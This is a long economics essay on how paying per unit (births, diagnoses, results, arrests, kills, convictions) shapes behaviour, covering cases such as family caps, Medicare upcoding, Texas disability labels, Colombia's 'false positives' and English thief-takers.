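Welfare for poor families seems to affect births less than baby bonuses do. Econlib (2009), an economics website, noted that researchers who study baby bonuses usually find fairly large effects, while most who study welfare find little or none.

Until the 1990s, American federal rules required every state to pay a family on welfare more when another child arrived. Starting with New Jersey in 1992, eighteen states adopted family caps, which ended this increase for children conceived while their mothers were on welfare. Kearney (2004), in *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?*, compared changes in birth rates from 1989 to 1998 in states with and without a cap. She found no sign that caps reduced births among women aged 15 to 34, and her estimates rule out a fall of more than 1 per cent.

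That result could still hide a real effect, since many women in that age range never go on welfare. If women on welfare had a tenth of all babies, a 10 per cent fall in their births would lower the total by only 1 per cent. Kearney therefore looked separately at groups who often received welfare. She could rule out a fall of more than 4 per cent in births to unmarried white teenagers. Second and later births to unmarried high-school dropouts seemed to rise about a year after a cap began, the opposite of what its supporters expected.

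An evaluation of New Jersey's cap, however, found that births to women on welfare fell and abortions rose. The state had meant to assign women at random to the old or the new rules, but more than a quarter of the caseworkers admitted using their own discretion. Horvath-Rose and Peters (2000) found that caps reduced the share of births outside marriage. Kearney objected that this share also falls when more mothers marry, and that the effects were implausibly large for a group made up mostly of women who would never need welfare.

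Many of the women in New Jersey also didn't know which rules applied to them. The same was true in Arkansas, where a similar experiment found no effect. That result is weak evidence too, because women can't respond to a rule they don't know about.

*Family Cap Provisions and Changes in Births and Abortions* suggests that some apparent effects of family caps had another cause. In states with a cap, births fell more among high-risk women who already had a child than among similar women who had none, as one would expect if the cap worked. But the same thing happened in states that reformed welfare without a cap.

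The United Kingdom later made a much larger cut. It stopped paying means-tested benefits for third and later children born on or after 6 April 2017, which cost families about £3,000 a year per affected child. *Does cutting child benefits reduce fertility in larger families?* (Reader, Portes and Patrick, 2025) used birth records from before and after the change to compare low-income families with better-off ones, and third and later births with first and second births. It found little or no fall in births.

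The size of the payment therefore can't explain why families responded to the bonus in Quebec but not to the limit in Britain. According to a Cato Institute brief on the British study, families may respond less to a cut than to an increase, and many parents may not have known about the limit. Quebec's bonus, by contrast, was front-page news the day after the government announced it.

Milligan thought the difference lay in who received the money. Among women in his data who resembled those in the American welfare studies, he found no statistically significant response, although the estimate for single mothers was large and very uncertain. Families with more income apart from the mother's earnings responded more strongly.

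Australia may be an exception to Milligan's finding. Akyol and Vergili (2026) report in *Future of Bonus Babies* that the extra births there were concentrated among mothers with little or no taxable income. But a mother with no taxable income may have a well-paid husband, and Milligan's measure would count her family as well off. Italy is a clearer exception. Dachille, De Paola and Nisticò (2025) found in *Guaranteed Minimum Income and Fertility* that a minimum income for poor households, introduced in 2019, had no effect on births nationally but raised them by 18 per cent over two years in the South. They attribute this partly to greater economic security, which is a different mechanism from a reward for each child.

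Money can lead some people to have children, but the best studies offer little evidence that parents on welfare have more children to get the extra benefit.

### Births moved past a start date

Changing a baby's date of birth by a few days is much easier for parents than having another baby. The Australian government announced its bonus only seven weeks before it took effect, too late for anyone to conceive a child in time for the start. But the bonus applied to all babies born on or after 1 July 2004, and not to those born even a day earlier.

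Gans and Leigh (2009), in *Born on the first of July*, used daily birth records around the deadline to estimate that parents moved more than 1,000 births, as Harvard's *Gans and Leigh on the "Baby Bump"* reports. They also found that more babies were born on 1 July 2004 than on any other day since their data began in 1975. According to Reuters' *Pregnant pause as Aussie mums wait for baby bonus* (2006), about 700 births were delayed by a week and 300 by more than two weeks. Most were caesareans or induced deliveries, for which parents and doctors could choose a later date.

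Parents moved births again in July 2006, when the bonus rose from A$3,166 to A$4,133. According to the magazine Eureka Street, a follow-up study found that they moved 687 births, or about 7 per cent. This implies a total of about 9,800 births, roughly the number in the whole country over two weeks.

A gain of less than A$1,000 changed the dates of about 7 per cent of the births near the deadline, whereas the e61 Institute estimates that the original A$3,000 raised the number of births by 6.5 per cent. Per dollar, the effect on dates was about three times as large as the effect on the number of births. But the bonus led to far more extra births than postponed ones, because only women due around the deadline could gain by waiting. For the same reason, the government lost little. A thousand postponed births cost it A$3 million, at A$3,000 each.

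### Diagnoses that bring in money

Parents who claim a baby bonus bear the cost of raising the child, whereas schools and hospitals paid per case decide how to classify other people. A hospital can also respond on a larger scale than a family that has one more child, because it can change how it codes thousands of patients and hire specialists to do it.

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. Many of these groups come in pairs, and the price is higher for patients with complications. Before 1988, hospitals could also put any patient over 69 in the higher-priced group. That year Medicare stopped using age and recalculated the prices, which changed the payment for 43 per cent of admissions.

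In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) compared diagnoses whose prices had changed by different amounts. She found that hospitals responded mainly by "upcoding", or moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. For-profit hospitals did this especially often. She found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of the patients who had become more profitable, or gave them more intensive or better care.

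Dafny's study is the clearest test of the prediction about effort. The same hospitals, facing the same price changes, could have found more patients, treated patients differently or changed what they wrote down. They mostly changed what they wrote down, which took the least effort.

A hospital may change a code without lying. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin point out in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* that complete records take time and money to produce. A hospital may not record a genuine complication until it is paid to, and in that case a higher price makes its records more accurate. Dafny's results don't show how many of the new codes were false, but Medicare paid more for much the same care either way.

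The problem has continued under later versions of the system. Using hospital records from five states, Crespin (2024) linked upcoding to as much as two-thirds of the growth in the highest-intensity cases between 2011 and 2019. The method adjusts for changes in the mix of patients, but it can't fully separate exaggeration from better record-keeping.

American schools have a similar incentive when a state pays them extra for each pupil they classify as disabled. The share of pupils classified this way rose from 8 to 12 per cent between 1977 and the late 1990s, according to NBER's *Fiscal Incentives Raise Student Disability Rates*. In *The impact of fiscal incentives on student disability rates*, Cullen (2003) investigated how much of the growth was due to money by studying more than 1,000 Texas school districts from 1991–92 to 1996–97. During those years, court rulings forced the state to change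 how it shared money between rich and poor districts. The new rules changed how much a district gained from classifying a pupil as disabled, by amounts unrelated to its pupils' health.

Cullen found that when the extra revenue per disabled pupil rose by 10 per cent, the disability rate rose by 1.4 per cent. The University of Michigan's *Many schools designate students as disabled to garner aid* reports that, across the state, the extra revenue grew by about 9 per cent a year and the disability rate by 3.6 per cent. By Cullen's estimate, that revenue growth would raise the disability rate by about 1.3 per cent a year, so money explains roughly 35 per cent of the rise. The published version of Cullen's study puts the share at nearly 40 per cent.

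This effect is substantial, but only slightly stronger than the effect of money on births. In Quebec, Milligan estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the first year's allowance raised births by about 1.1 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for disability labels in Texas. The difference is much smaller than one would expect if a label took almost no effort to produce and a child were hugely expensive.

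One reason may be that a disability label commits the school to providing special education. American taxpayers spent more than $32 billion on special education for 5.4 million pupils in 1993–94, or about $5,900 per pupil on top of the cost of ordinary schooling. A hospital that changes a code takes on no such duty. The incentive to claim a unit depends on what the recipient has to do afterward, as well as on the effort of claiming it.

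### More cases or better detection?

A large rise in the number of cases doesn't prove that a payment has gone wrong. Suppose a poor district has pupils with dyslexia whom it can't afford to help. If the state starts paying for each one, the district will identify more of them, and the number of cases will rise just as it would if the district were mislabelling healthy children. Cullen's study shows that money affected how many pupils were labelled, but it doesn't show whether the additional pupils needed help.

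A better test is to look at pupils near the borderline. Texas later did the reverse of paying for labels by capping the share of pupils in special education. The American Economic Association's *Getting the help they need* (2021) describes a study in which Briana Ballis and Katelyn Heath followed the pupils affected. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal special education cap* (2019) reports that those who lost their place were much less likely to finish high school. This suggests that many of them had real needs.

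But these pupils' test scores did not fall, they did not miss more school, and they were no more likely to repeat a year. If they had lost teaching they needed, we would expect at least some of these changes. Ballis and Heath found some evidence for another explanation, that pupils outside special education had to meet a higher standard to graduate. If so, the special education label itself helped pupils by lowering that standard, and we can't tell from the study how much the extra teaching helped.

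The Texas evidence therefore partly supports both sides. Schools there applied the label more often when it brought them more money, and at least some children were worse off without it. A payer who sees the count rise needs to find out what happens to the additional cases before deciding that they aren't genuine.

### The Duplessis orphans

A label that is easy for an institution to apply can also do great harm to the person who receives it. In the 1940s and 1950s, when Maurice Duplessis was premier of Quebec, Catholic religious orders ran many of the province's orphanages and asylums. Many of the children had been born to unmarried mothers and were not orphans. Doctors certified large numbers of healthy children as mentally deficient, and these children grew up in psychiatric institutions, often with little schooling.

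The misclassification is well documented. In 1954 the provincial government turned Mont-Providence, a Montreal institution that educated children, into a psychiatric hospital, and children already living there became psychiatric patients. In 1997 Quebec's ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation for the survivors. The premier apologised in 1999, and in 2001 the province offered those who had been wrongly confined C$10,000 each, plus C$1,000 for every year in an institution.

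The motive is much more disputed. The usual explanation is that subsidies were higher for a psychiatric patient than for an orphan, with the rates often quoted as C$2.75 and C$1.25 a day. In 1999 Léo-Paul Lauzon and Martin Poirier estimated that the Church gained about C$70 million from the arrangement, but a representative of one of the religious orders rejected their claims. Estimates of the number of children vary widely, and survivors' allegations of medical experiments and secret burials remain contested.

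A higher subsidy gave the institutions a reason to relabel children, but that doesn't show that money motivated each diagnosis. Prejudice against children born outside marriage and a shortage of other places for them could have had the same result. Mont-Providence is the best evidence for the financial explanation, because its children can't all have become ill when the building's legal status changed. Nobody has compared Quebec institutions that stood to gain different amounts, as Cullen did for Texas.

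### Paying councils for families "turned around"

Some governments try to avoid these problems by paying for good results instead of cases. They then need someone to certify each result, so they end up paying per certificate.

The British government launched the Troubled Families programme after riots in English cities in 2011. It asked councils to work with about 120,000 families who had problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. CIPFA's *No benefit from Troubled Families programme* (2016) reports that all 152 of England's upper-tier councils took part and could receive up to £4,000 per family. They got some of the money when they took a family on, and the rest when the family met targets for crime, school attendance and behaviour, or when an adult moved into lasting work.

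The first phase of the Troubled Families Programme cost about £448 million. When it ended in 2015, councils had reported turning around 99 per cent of the families. Manchester claimed success with all 2,385 of its families (Portes, 2016, *The Troubled Families Programme*).

For the national evaluation, Bewley, George and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, used official records to study families' employment, benefit claims, school attendance and child welfare. Puffett (2016), in *Troubled Families programme 'has little impact'*, quotes their conclusion that they found no "consistent evidence" of "any significant or systematic impact". Local Government Lawyer's *Troubled Families programme had "no impact" on outcomes* reports that most of their estimates were statistically insignificant and a few were positive or negative.

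The councils' figures and the evaluation could both be correct. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), which carried out the evaluation, explains why in *The trouble with the Troubled Families programme*. The councils counted families whose lives had improved, whereas NIESR estimated how many more had improved than would have without the programme.

The difference is especially large for families in crisis. Councils chose them when things were going badly, and many such families recover somewhat without any help. Suppose half would meet the targets anyway. A council that took on 100 families and did nothing could claim for 50. If it took on 200 to fill a quota of 100, it could claim for the whole quota without inventing anything. An auditor who checked the claims against school and police records would find that every family in them had improved.

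Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme 'had no significant impact'* (2016) reports that the evaluators criticised the payment rules because councils could collect money for the normal ups and downs of family life. Councils could therefore easily produce the paid unit by certifying improvements that would have happened anyway.

Portes, one of the evaluation's authors, went further in a personal capacity, accusing the government of misrepresenting data to make the programme look successful. He also complained that nobody had challenged the councils' astonishing results. Ministers had a reason not to check those results too closely, since a high success rate was good news for them as well as for the councils.

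The programme could have had a small benefit that the evaluation missed because the records were imperfect, and the evaluation credited it with expanding councils' capacity for family work. But Rutter notes in *Troubled Families takeaways* that the savings ministers expected did not appear. If the programme had transformed the lives of nearly 120,000 families, some of that change should have shown up in the official figures.

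### Choosing when to report a trainee

Job-training agencies in the United States earned rewards partly by choosing when their results were measured. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded local agencies to train poor and unemployed people, and gave extra money to those that met performance standards. One important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. The agency chose that day, which could be up to 90 days after the training ended.

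This made a success easier to obtain than it looked. Suppose a trainee in unstable work has a 40 per cent chance of being employed on any given day, and that each month is independent of the last. If the agency checks once, it has a 40 per cent chance of a success. If it can check up to three times, a month apart, and stop as soon as the trainee has a job, its chance rises to 78 per cent, even though the trainee is no more employable.

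*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that agencies tended to report trainees quickly once they had found work, and to keep unemployed trainees enrolled until the time limit. Agencies also shifted bad results into accounting years when they would do less damage to the agency's award.

Like the Australian parents, the agencies were changing a date. This led to some misspent bonuses, and Courty and Marschke found evidence that it also made the training less effective, which suggests that the agencies were managing their reports with time and money that could have gone to trainees.

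## Do payments per arrest, conviction or kill deter crime?

Paying police per arrest can increase punishment while reducing deterrence. Arresting the wrong person wastes public money, as a job-training agency does when it misreports a result, but it also punishes him for a crime he didn't commit, which weakens his reason for obeying the law.

### The net penalty

Someone who is thinking of committing a crime has to compare what may happen to him if he does it with what may happen if he doesn't. Suppose the state punishes offenders with probability p and innocent people with probability r, and the sanction S is the same for both. On average, offending costs a person pS and staying honest costs him rS. The difference is the *net penalty*:

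(p − r)S

Only this difference deters. If the police punished everybody, p and r would both equal 1, and a thief would lose nothing by stealing.

Paying police per arrest can weaken deterrence even as arrests rise. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are offenders, and every arrest leads to a sanction as unpleasant as losing $100. At first the police arrest 30 per cent of offenders and 2 per cent of everyone else, which makes 30 + 18 = 48 arrests. Offending therefore raises a person's expected penalty by (0.30 − 0.02) × $100 = $28. The town then starts paying its officers for each arrest. Because innocent people are easier to find than offenders, the officers now arrest 20 per cent of offenders and 10 per cent of everyone else. Arrests more than double to 20 + 90 = 110, but the added penalty for offending falls by nearly two-thirds, to $10.

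Most of this damage comes from officers spending less time on real offenders. Random arrests also catch some offenders whom detectives missed. If detectives catch a share d of offenders for what they did, and officers arrest a share r of everyone else at random, then p = d + (1 − d)r and the net penalty is d(1 − r)S. In the example, d falls from about 29 per cent to 11 per cent. If it had stayed at 29 per cent, the extra wrongful arrests would have cut the net penalty only from 28 to about 26.

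A payment can also strengthen deterrence if it makes officers work harder to catch the right people. With r at 10 per cent, the town would return to its old net penalty if officers caught 38 per cent of offenders. The mayor can't work out from the number of arrests which effect the payment has had, because wrongful and rightful arrests count the same.

The formula doesn't account for differences between the risks people believe they face, which guide their behavior, and the real ones, which may be very different. It also ignores how risks vary between groups. If officers find it easiest to arrest poor young men, r may come close to p for them, while richer residents notice no change. These young men then have little reason to obey the law, even if the town's average net penalty is high.

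### Colombia's "false positives"

In the 2000s, Colombian soldiers earned rewards for killing guerrillas, and some murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The UN human rights office thinks there may have been as many as 5,000 victims. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) investigated how far the rewards were responsible.

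Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002, after peace talks with the guerrillas failed, and made fighting them his main policy. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers to about 430,000 by the end of the decade. Commanders soon began to reward combat kills with leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier told Philip Alston, a UN investigator, that a killing would earn his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" it before important holidays.

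In November 2005 a secret army directive added a price list for killing or capturing members of armed groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. The cash was in principle for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some of them collected it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders and set no limit for the rank and file. A unit could claim a reward for an operation that no superior had authorized, and it could justify a killing with intelligence gathered afterwards.

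The soldiers were rewarded for each guerrilla death they reported, and these reports were easy to fake. They lured people to remote places, killed them and planted weapons on the bodies. They usually chose people they knew were not guerrillas, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. Some of the staging was careless. Photographs showed one dead man with his right boot on his left foot, and tests showed that a gun in a victim's hand had not been fired.

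Alston reported estimates that up to 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. Even so, it's hard to explain the murders by leave alone. A soldier with a 1.5 per cent chance of, say, a twenty-year sentence risks an average of about 110 days in prison for 15 days' leave. Either soldiers thought their own risk was much smaller, or they had more at stake than leave. There is evidence for the second explanation. One colonel, who confessed to 57 false positives, said that his superior set targets for killings and that officers who missed them lost their posts. Such a quota works like a payment per unit, except that it punishes officers who fall short.

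### What the Colombian data show

Acemoglu and colleagues used records kept by CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation that draws on newspapers and on reports from the clergy, who are present even in remote areas. Its count is cautious, listing 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, whereas newspapers citing judicial investigations mentioned more than 4,000. The main analysis covers 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, and treats 2003 to 2008 as the years when the incentives were in force. The table gives averages per municipality per year.

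| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with false positives | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Incidents in which the state killed real rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Rebels killed in them | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Incidents with false positives became thirteen times as common while the incentives lasted, and then almost stopped. The number of real rebels killed fell. The guerrillas were retreating to remoter areas at the time, and a single bombardment in September 2002 had inflated the earlier average by killing 260 of them, so the fall does not prove that soldiers gave up on real combat. But because fewer rebels were dying, it is hard to dismiss the dead civilians as accidental casualties of heavier fighting.

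Timing alone is weak evidence, because much else changed in Colombia after 2002. The researchers therefore looked for places where the same rewards should have had a stronger effect. Their model extends the one by Holmstrom and Milgrom, in which effort moves towards whatever the payer measures. An officer can put effort into killing guerrillas or into killing civilians and disguising them. If neither kind of effort makes the other harder, the amount he puts into killing civilians is

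πsα / c.

Here s is the strength of the incentive, π is how much the officer cares about it, α is how easily a dead civilian passes for a guerrilla, and c is how quickly each further killing of this kind becomes more burdensome to him. Because s, π and α are multiplied together, a reward does the most harm where officers are ambitious and nobody checks the bodies.

The researchers used rank to measure ambition. The army had expanded so fast that it ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of some brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and colonels needed results to achieve it. The researchers used the quality of the local courts to measure how easily soldiers could pass off a murder as a combat death. For each municipality, they calculated the share of all complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned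 court officials. Using a share avoids the problem that people in badly governed places may complain less about everything.

False positives rose significantly more where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where the courts were worse. Neither kind of place had followed a different trend in 2002, the year before the incentives began, and both differences had disappeared by 2009. Comparing areas with better and worse courts also helps distinguish murder from accident. If the dead civilians had been bystanders in real battles, real rebel deaths should also have risen more where courts were worse, because officers who could pass bystanders off as rebels would have had more reason to fight. The researchers found no such increase.

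They then estimated what would have happened under the same rewards with different officers or courts. If generals had led every brigade, there would have been 6 to 7 per cent fewer false positives. If every municipality had had courts as good as the best, there would have been about 10 per cent fewer. Either change would have altered the number of real rebels killed by about 2 per cent or less, so better checks would hardly have weakened the army's fight against the rebels.

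These percentages are small compared with a thirteenfold rise. Most of the increase happened across the country, in places with both good and bad courts, so comparing municipalities can't explain it. The claim that the rewards caused most of the murders therefore rests largely on timing, with support from soldiers' and officers' accounts. Acemoglu and colleagues state that their estimates are not causal.

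The evidence on courts is stronger than the evidence on colonels. When the researchers allowed each municipality its own long-term trend, the result for courts hardly changed, but the estimated effect of colonels shrank by 30 to 50 per cent and was no longer statistically significant in some versions. Colonels also led less than 1 per cent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so they contributed little to the first two years of the rise.

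Even if colonels were worse than generals at controlling their troops, that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because colonels led even more of the brigades after 2008, when false positives had almost ended. One case also suggests that a commander's choices mattered. A general took over a brigade that a colonel had led, investigated its many reported kills and dismissed the officer behind a large number of them. Reported kills then fell from 181 a year to 60.

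It's less clear why the murders stopped. In 2008 the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government then changed the reward rules, removed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. Soldiers now gained less from a false positive and risked more. Because both changes happened at the same time, we can't separate their effects using the data.

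### Did the rewards make Colombia safer?

Acemoglu and colleagues found that in places where ambitious colonels gave the incentives more force, attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries, the right-wing armed groups that fought the guerrillas, did not fall relative to other places. Government attacks on armed groups became less common there. The researchers speculate that the murders destroyed people's trust in the army.

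The study shows that areas where the incentives were stronger did no better than the rest. That is a good reason to doubt the rewards, but it doesn't settle whether the campaign as a whole worked. Guerrilla attacks across the country fell from an average of 0.96 per municipality per year before 2003 to 0.33 while the incentives were in force, and Uribe's policy as a whole, with its much larger army, may well have contributed to that.

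The courts also got worse in places with more colonels, judging by the share of complaints that were about the courts. In the model, officers who profit from false positives benefit from weak courts, and some officers have corrupted or obstructed investigations. The statistical evidence for this decline is weaker, because in some versions of the analysis these places were already following a different trend in 2002. If the finding is right, paying per kill can weaken the courts that are needed to detect false claims.

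The net penalty helps to explain why such a policy could fail. A farmer who thinks about joining the guerrillas compares his risk of death as a guerrilla with his risk as a civilian, and every false positive raises the risk for civilians. The murders were probably too few to bring the two risks close together in most of Colombia, but they were concentrated in some places and among the poorest people. In the worst-hit municipality, soldiers killed 470 civilians per 100,000 inhabitants in this way over the whole period on record.

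The same pattern has appeared in the Philippines, where a police officer told Amnesty International that headquarters secretly paid between 8,000 and 15,000 pesos ($161 to $302) for each drug suspect killed in an "encounter", and nothing for an arrest. In Vietnam, American commanders set quotas for enemy dead, and some units gave three days' leave for a confirmed kill. Soldiers counted dead civilians as enemy dead. One recalled the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning Viet Cong. In both countries, the people who earned the reward also decided who counted as a suspect or an enemy, and those they killed could not dispute the decision.

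### The English thief-takers

A criminal conviction should be much harder to fake than a combat death, because a court has to hear the evidence first. England paid for convictions for more than a century. In the 1690s it had no professional police force, and the law required victims of serious crimes to prosecute the culprits themselves. Many didn't, because finding a thief took time, going to court cost money, and a successful prosecution might send a neighbour to the gallows. According to London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants*, Parliament offered rewards because of this reluctance and a fear of rising crime.

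An act of 1692 promised £40 to anyone who caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber. Later acts extended the offer to coiners, burglars and housebreakers, and paid £10 for sheep and cattle thieves. Royal proclamations, in force for most of the time from 1720 to June 1752, added £100 for street robbers in and around London. The reward for a London robber could therefore reach £140, at a time when an artisan's family spent about £40 a year.

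Judges usually split each reward among several people. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) found in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* that seven people typically shared a reward, and that at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, rewards were paid for about 95 per cent of eligible convictions. In one 1730 case, ten men shared the money. The constable who made the arrests got £50, the wounded victim got £12, and an accomplice who had betrayed the robber got £30 and escaped prosecution.

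The system was weak because juries heard evidence from people who would share the reward if the defendant was convicted. Some of these witnesses were thief-takers, who made a living by catching thieves and returning stolen goods to their owners for a fee. The most famous was Jonathan Wild, who was responsible for as many as 150 prosecutions between 1714 and 1724. As the blogger carolineld (2009) explains, Wild was good at finding stolen property because his own gang had stolen it. He also handed over thieves who were rivals or had fallen out of favour with him. Like the Hanoi farmers with their breeding stock, Wild kept a supply of thieves he could turn in for rewards, and they brought him stolen goods in the meantime. The authorities executed him in 1725.

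In the scandal of 1754, a gang staged the crime as well. Stephen McDaniel, John Berry, James Egan and James Salmon arranged for two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob Salmon on the highway at Deptford, just outside London, and then gave evidence against them at Maidstone. Joseph Cox, the high constable of the surrounding district, uncovered the plot, and the Old Bailey convicted the four thief-takers of conspiracy in 1756.

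Cox described the gang's methods that year in *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions*. According to the book's full title, the gang got innocent people convicted and shared the rewards. A porter named Kidden had already been hanged at Tyburn because of evidence from McDaniel, Berry and others, according to the title page of *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, a 1755 pamphlet.

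The two cases damage deterrence differently. Kidden's conviction raised r, because he had not committed the robbery for which he died. Kelly and Ellis did take part in a robbery, so a jury that examined only the events at Deptford would have found a real crime. But the reward had produced that crime, so other robbers could learn nothing from what happened to them about their own chances of being punished.

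### How common was thief-making?

Historians disagree about whether the McDaniel gang was exceptional. Ruth Paley, who has studied London's thief-takers, believes that corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker doubt it. They identified 485 people who received a share of a reward between 1728 and 1733, and 91.5 per cent appear in only one of the court sessions for which records survive. Most of those whose role is known were victims or witnesses who had chased a thief or seen something useful. There is little evidence of fraud outside the two great scandals, though John Waller repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery between 1730 and 1732.

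The count of names is good evidence that most recipients were not professionals, but weaker evidence of how much harm the professionals did. Records survive for 28 of the 48 sessions in those years, so some regular recipients will appear only once. Between 1749 and 1751, the known thief-takers and an early group of detectives together took part in almost half of the London cases that earned rewards. A successful false accusation leaves the same record as a true one, so nobody can now say how many of these convictions were wrongful, and r in eighteenth-century London remains unknown.

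People could also earn a reward without lying outright. The money was payable only if the jury convicted on the capital charge. Juries often avoided this by convicting on a lesser charge, as they did for 38 per cent of the people they found guilty of theft at the Old Bailey between 1720 and 1790. A witness who wanted the £40 therefore had a reason to push for the capital charge, and some prosecutors may have relabelled ordinary theft as highway robbery by exaggerating the thief's violence. In 1816 John Townshend, an experienced police officer, told a parliamentary committee that his colleagues were "dangerous creatures" because they could tip an evenly balanced case towards a conviction that paid them.

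### Did the rewards deter robbers?

The rewards brought more people to court. Clayton and Shoemaker found over two-thirds more prosecutions for highway robbery in London when the £100 reward was available than when it had lapsed. Between 1720 and 1751, juries also convicted 52.8 per cent of people accused of highway robbery on the full charge, compared with 32.6 per cent for all offences. When Parliament ended the automatic rewards in 1818, the share of Old Bailey trials for crimes that had carried them fell from 10.5 to 6.8 per cent.

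Some of the rise in prosecutions may reflect a rise in robbery, since the government issued its proclamations when it thought robbery was increasing. Fear of crime can also increase prosecutions without any change in the reward. London Lives describes how Londoners began to press charges more often in late 1747, well before most soldiers had come home from war, because they expected a crime wave when the soldiers returned. The drop after 1818 may also have other causes, since trials of all kinds were increasing quickly and the number for these crimes rose slightly.

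Still, the rewards plausibly raised p, the chance that a real robber would end up in court. They also helped to create an early detective force, the Bow Street Runners. The novelist and magistrate Henry Fielding gathered this small group of men at his house in Bow Street in 1749. He paid them a retainer and relied on reward money for the rest of their income. He could hardly have afforded them without the rewards.

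The rewards also worked against deterrence by giving juries a reason to disbelieve honest witnesses. By the 1780s people were calling the payments "blood money", and the defence lawyer William Garrow regularly taunted prosecution witnesses about it. He asked one thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?", and the jury acquitted the defendants. Officials gave jurors' distrust as one reason for ending the £100 rewards in 1752 and the £40 rewards in 1818. A payment for testimony lowers p if it makes guilty people harder to convict.

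The sanction, S, changed in a similar way. More full convictions meant more death sentences. Between 1783 and 1787, London executed 231 people for the three main crimes that earned rewards, more than two-thirds of all its executions. These executions caused an outcry, and from 1788 the government pardoned many more of the condemned. Clayton and Shoemaker conclude that the rewards helped to turn the public against the death penalty, which the rewards' designers had not intended.

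We can't tell how all of this changed the number of robberies, because nobody counted the robberies that went unprosecuted. The English system looks better than the Colombian one, mainly because some false claims were exposed at trial, while none were exposed by reports of combat. The English system also seems to have improved over time. The legal historian John Langbein has argued that the presence of thief-takers led judges to allow defence lawyers into London trials. These lawyers could check the claims of paid witnesses by cross-examining them.

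### Police who keep the money

American police forces rarely earn a bounty for each conviction, but many can keep cash, cars and other property that they seize from suspects, a practice called forfeiture. Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders Keepers*, found that police made more drug arrests when they could keep more of what they seized. They also found that local governments took back part of the gain by cutting police budgets, and that police responded to what they kept after those cuts rather than to the share set by law.

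More drug arrests could mean that officers caught more dealers or that they neglected other crimes. On a related question, Goldstein, Sances and You found in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* that police in cities that depend more on fines, fees and forfeitures solve a smaller share of violent and property crimes. In the formula, p is lower for these crimes, even if officers are busy. But reliance on fines may not be the cause, since a city that is short of money may both rely on fines and have a weak police force.

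Some evidence suggests that rewarding police can reduce crime. A 1984 federal law let local police keep most of the proceeds from seizures they made jointly with federal agents, which was a much bigger change in states with strict rules of their own. Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, compared these places and found that crime fell where police gained most from the law. Drug arrests rose, and so did road deaths, apparently because officers spent less time on traffic. The extra money may have reduced crime by paying for more policing, regardless of its effect on officers' priorities. A fairer comparison would have been with a grant of the same size, which would have provided the money without rewarding seizures.

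These studies measure arrests, solved crimes and reported crime, but not how often police arrested or took property from innocent people, so we can't calculate the net penalty from them. A fall in crime is encouraging, but it may have come with wrongful seizures.

### Why bounty hunters do better

Payment for captured fugitives seems to work better. In many American states, a defendant who can't afford bail pays a fee to a bail bondsman, who promises the court the full amount. If the defendant misses trial, the bondsman has to pay unless someone brings the defendant back, so he may hire a bounty hunter. Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, compared defendants released through a bondsman with similar defendants released on other terms. The first group were less likely to miss their court date, and those who ran were less likely to stay free for long.

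Unlike the thief-takers, a bounty hunter doesn't choose his target. A court has already named the person, and he earns his fee only by delivering that person, so he can't profit from accusing a stranger. He also can't create more fugitives, and a jail can check a prisoner's identity in minutes. These limits keep r for flight close to zero, so almost all of any increase in the chance of capture adds to the net penalty.

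Bondsmen choose their clients and may prefer people who were likely to turn up in court anyway. Helland and Tabarrok tried to allow for this by comparing defendants with similar records and charges, but a bondsman may notice things about a client that aren't in the records. Their results also concern people who skip court, so they don't show that paying bounty hunters to find unknown burglars would work, because someone would then have to decide who committed the burglary.

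### A fine that became a price

The net penalty can fall even when nobody punishes an innocent person. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers sometimes had to wait with children whose parents came late. Some centres introduced a small fine for lateness and others did not. More parents came late at the centres with a fine, and lateness stayed high after those centres dropped it.

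The teachers correctly identified who was late, and punctual parents paid nothing, so r was zero. The formula gives the right answer only if S includes guilt and embarrassment as well as money. Suppose a parent minds keeping a teacher waiting as much as losing $10. If a $3 fine makes her feel that she is buying extra childcare, and her guilt shrinks to the equivalent of $2, she now minds being late only as much as losing $5. Removing the fine doesn't help if she still thinks the teacher's time is for sale, because she then minds being late only as much as losing $2.

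Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a different explanation. Parents may at first have been unsure how a centre would react if they were often late, then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. In this explanation, guilt matters less, and the centres' mistake was revealing how little they could do. Both explanations fit the rise in lateness and the fact that it stayed high after the fine was removed.

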